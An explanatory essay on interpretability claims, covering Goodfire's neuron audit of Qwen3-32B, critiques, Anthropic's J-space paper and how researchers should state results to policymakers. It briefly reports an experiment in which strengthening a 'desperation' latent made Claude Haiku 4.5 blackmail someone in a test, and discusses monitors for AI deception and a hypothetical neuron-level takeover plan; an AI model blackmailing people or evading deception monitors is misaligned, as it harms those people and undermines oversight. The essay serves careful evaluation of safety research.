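The first two figures concern the same model, so the neurons can't have become any cleaner. The test changed, and Cammarata had much better AI assistants in 2026. The choice of test can decide whether a neuron passes. For example, a neuron might be very active on "diy", less active on other words for home repairs, and slightly active on "iy" in unrelated words. Most people would say it has one main meaning, but it would have failed in 2023 if the explanation "do-it-yourself projects" captured only 30 per cent of the variation in its activity. Scoring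 the new descriptions of the 500 neurons by the old test would show how much of the improvement comes from better explanations. The sample size is less of a concern, because the margin of error is only about four percentage points either way.

The third figure changes the model and also the unit. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers:

`value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)`

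Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate that lets the second through or blocks it. If the first factor is 4 and the second is −3, the value is −12, and the neuron subtracts 12 times its column from the residual stream. The neuron can therefore act in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles. Neurons in GPT-2 XL use a different function and their values hardly go below zero, so they have only one pole that matters.

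If a neuron's positive pole responds to French text and its negative pole to tax law, the audit would count two clean poles, whereas the older method would count one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If 90 per cent of poles are clean, between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have two clean poles, depending on how many of the remaining poles share a neuron. But we can't tell from this figure how many of those neurons have a single meaning.

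For these reasons, TheZvi warns against comparing 1.7 and 90 per cent directly. The share of poles that nobody understands may matter more to an auditor. Cammarata puts it at 2 to 4 per cent, with about another 7 per cent having two related jobs. In a model with a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### Objections and later evidence

Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

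*The Beauty of Something Grown* gives an invented example to support Cammarata, but the example also shows why the definition matters. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but all come from Italy. A clever person can find a link between the items on almost any list. To test the link, researchers have to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. They should also apply the same procedure to random directions. If their AI assistants found one main job for 60 per cent of those, finding one for 90 per cent of neurons would be much less impressive.

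According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A more realistic plan could well involve thousands of neurons that each have a harmless-sounding description.

On 10 November, Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They compare neurons with random directions and test the descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activity. These are the right kinds of test, but all five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent check.

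Some support came from outside Goodfire two weeks later. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output of models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The same neuron can still activate on texts about unrelated subjects. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has one meaning if judged by its output but at least two if judged by the texts that activate it, and an automatic description based on those texts didn't mention "John" at all.

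Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so readable neurons don't offer a simple way to control each fact.

Cammarata may be right about neurons even if superposition exists elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because she sees much more need to compress information in the residual stream. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, overlapping features would still affect steering vectors and most probes, which work on the residual stream.

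Neurons are probably more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. It doesn't follow that anyone can find a dangerous plan by reading them.

### From hypothesis to headline

Some of the strongest praise for the essay came from people who don't do interpretability research. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". His colleague Dean Ball suggested it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. TheZvi quotes an observer whose feed was half OpenAI staff outside interpretability celebrating the essay and half interpretability researchers saying it was fine.

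Press coverage varied. The headline of Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider, connects the theory to fears that AI could destroy humanity. *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, is more careful. It keeps the word "hypothesis" and notes that making a model more readable doesn't mean people can find or prevent every dangerous behaviour.

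IBTimes UK suggests that if models are more legible than people have claimed, arguments about oversight and regulation that rest on their opacity become weaker. Legibility could equally strengthen the case for regulation, because inspectors can learn more from a legible model, so a law requiring inspections would achieve more.

### J-space and consciousness

The title of Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the J-space includes the term "global workspace", which comes from one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness. The theory holds that we become conscious of information when it enters a store shared by many processes in the brain. A reader who accepts the theory and hears that Claude has such a workspace may conclude that Claude is conscious.

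The paper takes no position on whether the model is phenomenally conscious, or has experiences. Its experiments test whether certain words in the model's activations influence its reasoning and what it reports. They could at most show something like what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that the model can use information for reasoning and speech.

Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* opens with the demonstration in which researchers asked Claude to introspect while it counted to five. The headline mentions only a search, but the demonstration can easily make readers think that researchers found consciousness. The J-lens did list "consciousness" among other words, which is evidence that the model represented the topic without writing about it, but not that it had an experience. The researchers had just told the model to introspect, so the word is unsurprising. If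 they had asked it to think hard about dinner, the lens would presumably have listed words about food.

### Brain scans and human words

Both Amodei and *The Beauty of Something Grown* use the appealing image of a "brain scan" for these methods. The essay describes a future in which a near-perfect "brain scan" monitors every model in use for signs of deception, but it makes clear that this doesn't exist yet.

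The comparison to an MRI scan is misleading. Researchers can see a model in more detail than a scan shows a brain, because a developer can record every number in the model exactly. But the comparison overstates how well they can make a diagnosis. Doctors can estimate how often a scan misses a tumour because surgeons and pathologists later find out who had one. Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed cases of strategic deception, so nobody knows how often a "scan" for it would be wrong.

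Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and how changing that number would affect its play. The numbers in a language model are just as open to inspection, but nobody can explain most of them in this way.

Human words for features can mislead regulators, who are likely to imagine a single switch for deception when they hear about "the deception feature". Cammarata considers "deception" a useful first description, but expects the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that researchers would have to examine.

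Of the latents labeled as desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one led to blackmail when researchers strengthened it. A headline based on that label, such as "Desperate AI turned to blackmail," would attribute to the model a feeling that nobody had tested for. It would also omit that researchers had strengthened the latent and that the model generally refuses otherwise. "A pattern that made the model blackmail someone in a test when researchers strengthened it" is clumsier, but it describes only what happened in the experiment.

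### Who benefits from a claim

Andreessen Horowitz, which told two governments that a common argument for safety rules was out of date, invests in AI companies. Anthropic sells Claude and has a large interpretability team, so it benefits if governments see interpretability as central to safety. Nanda, who criticised Cammarata's essay, works for a competitor of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Goodfire is an interpretability company that was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. It has changed its mind about the best method. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* presented what it called a state-of-the-art SAE for Llama 3 8B. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the venture firm Sequoia Capital's page for an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, mentions "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". If Cammarata is right, the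 neurons had much less superposition to resolve.

This doesn't make the new essay less credible, since Cammarata is arguing against a theory he helped establish, and Goodfire published the essay even though it undermines the main reason for training SAEs. But a customer or official who accepted "resolving superposition" as a finished result would now have to reconsider.

People without a product to sell can also exaggerate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. They admit they didn't calculate this figure but say they stand by it. A policymaker should give it no more weight than the claim of "resolved".

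### What a claim to policymakers should state

A short claim can still include the model, the method, the comparison, the error rate and who checked the result. A demonstration that impressed Yudkowsky in 2024 is a good test case. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce asked a small Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. They looked at which positions in its activations were most active and read automatic summaries of what usually activates them. Some summaries mentioned dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the positions for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

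| Item | What to state | For the 9.11 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and size | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, far smaller than commercial models |
| Method | What the researchers read or edited | They suppressed positions with summaries about dates and Bible verses |
| Comparison | Results without the edit, with random edits and with simpler methods | The answer was wrong without the edit; Yudkowsky and Soares mention no random edits |
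| Error rate | How often the method fails, and on how many cases | Unknown, since they describe a single question |
| Who checked it | Anyone independent who repeated the work | Transluce put the demonstration online, so anyone can try it |

The demonstration supports the claim that associations with dates and Bible verses probably contributed to one mistake by one small model. It provides little evidence of whether the same method would correct other mistakes, which a legislator would need to know before relying on the method.

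A monitor's error rate has to include false alarms on ordinary traffic, because most alarms may be false when the monitored behaviour is rare.

Andreessen Horowitz could have included these details in 2023 by writing, "Researchers at Anthropic have found features in a one-layer language model that they consider much easier to interpret than its neurons. Nobody has shown that the method works on commercial models or makes any model safer." This is about as long as the sentence the firm sent to Parliament, but it would have given the Lords no reason to stop worrying that AI models are black boxes.

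An accurate summary of Goodfire's result would be just as short: "In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire's researchers judged that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, and could not explain 2 to 4 per cent. Nobody outside the company has repeated the audit, and the figure does not show whether the descriptions would help detect deception."
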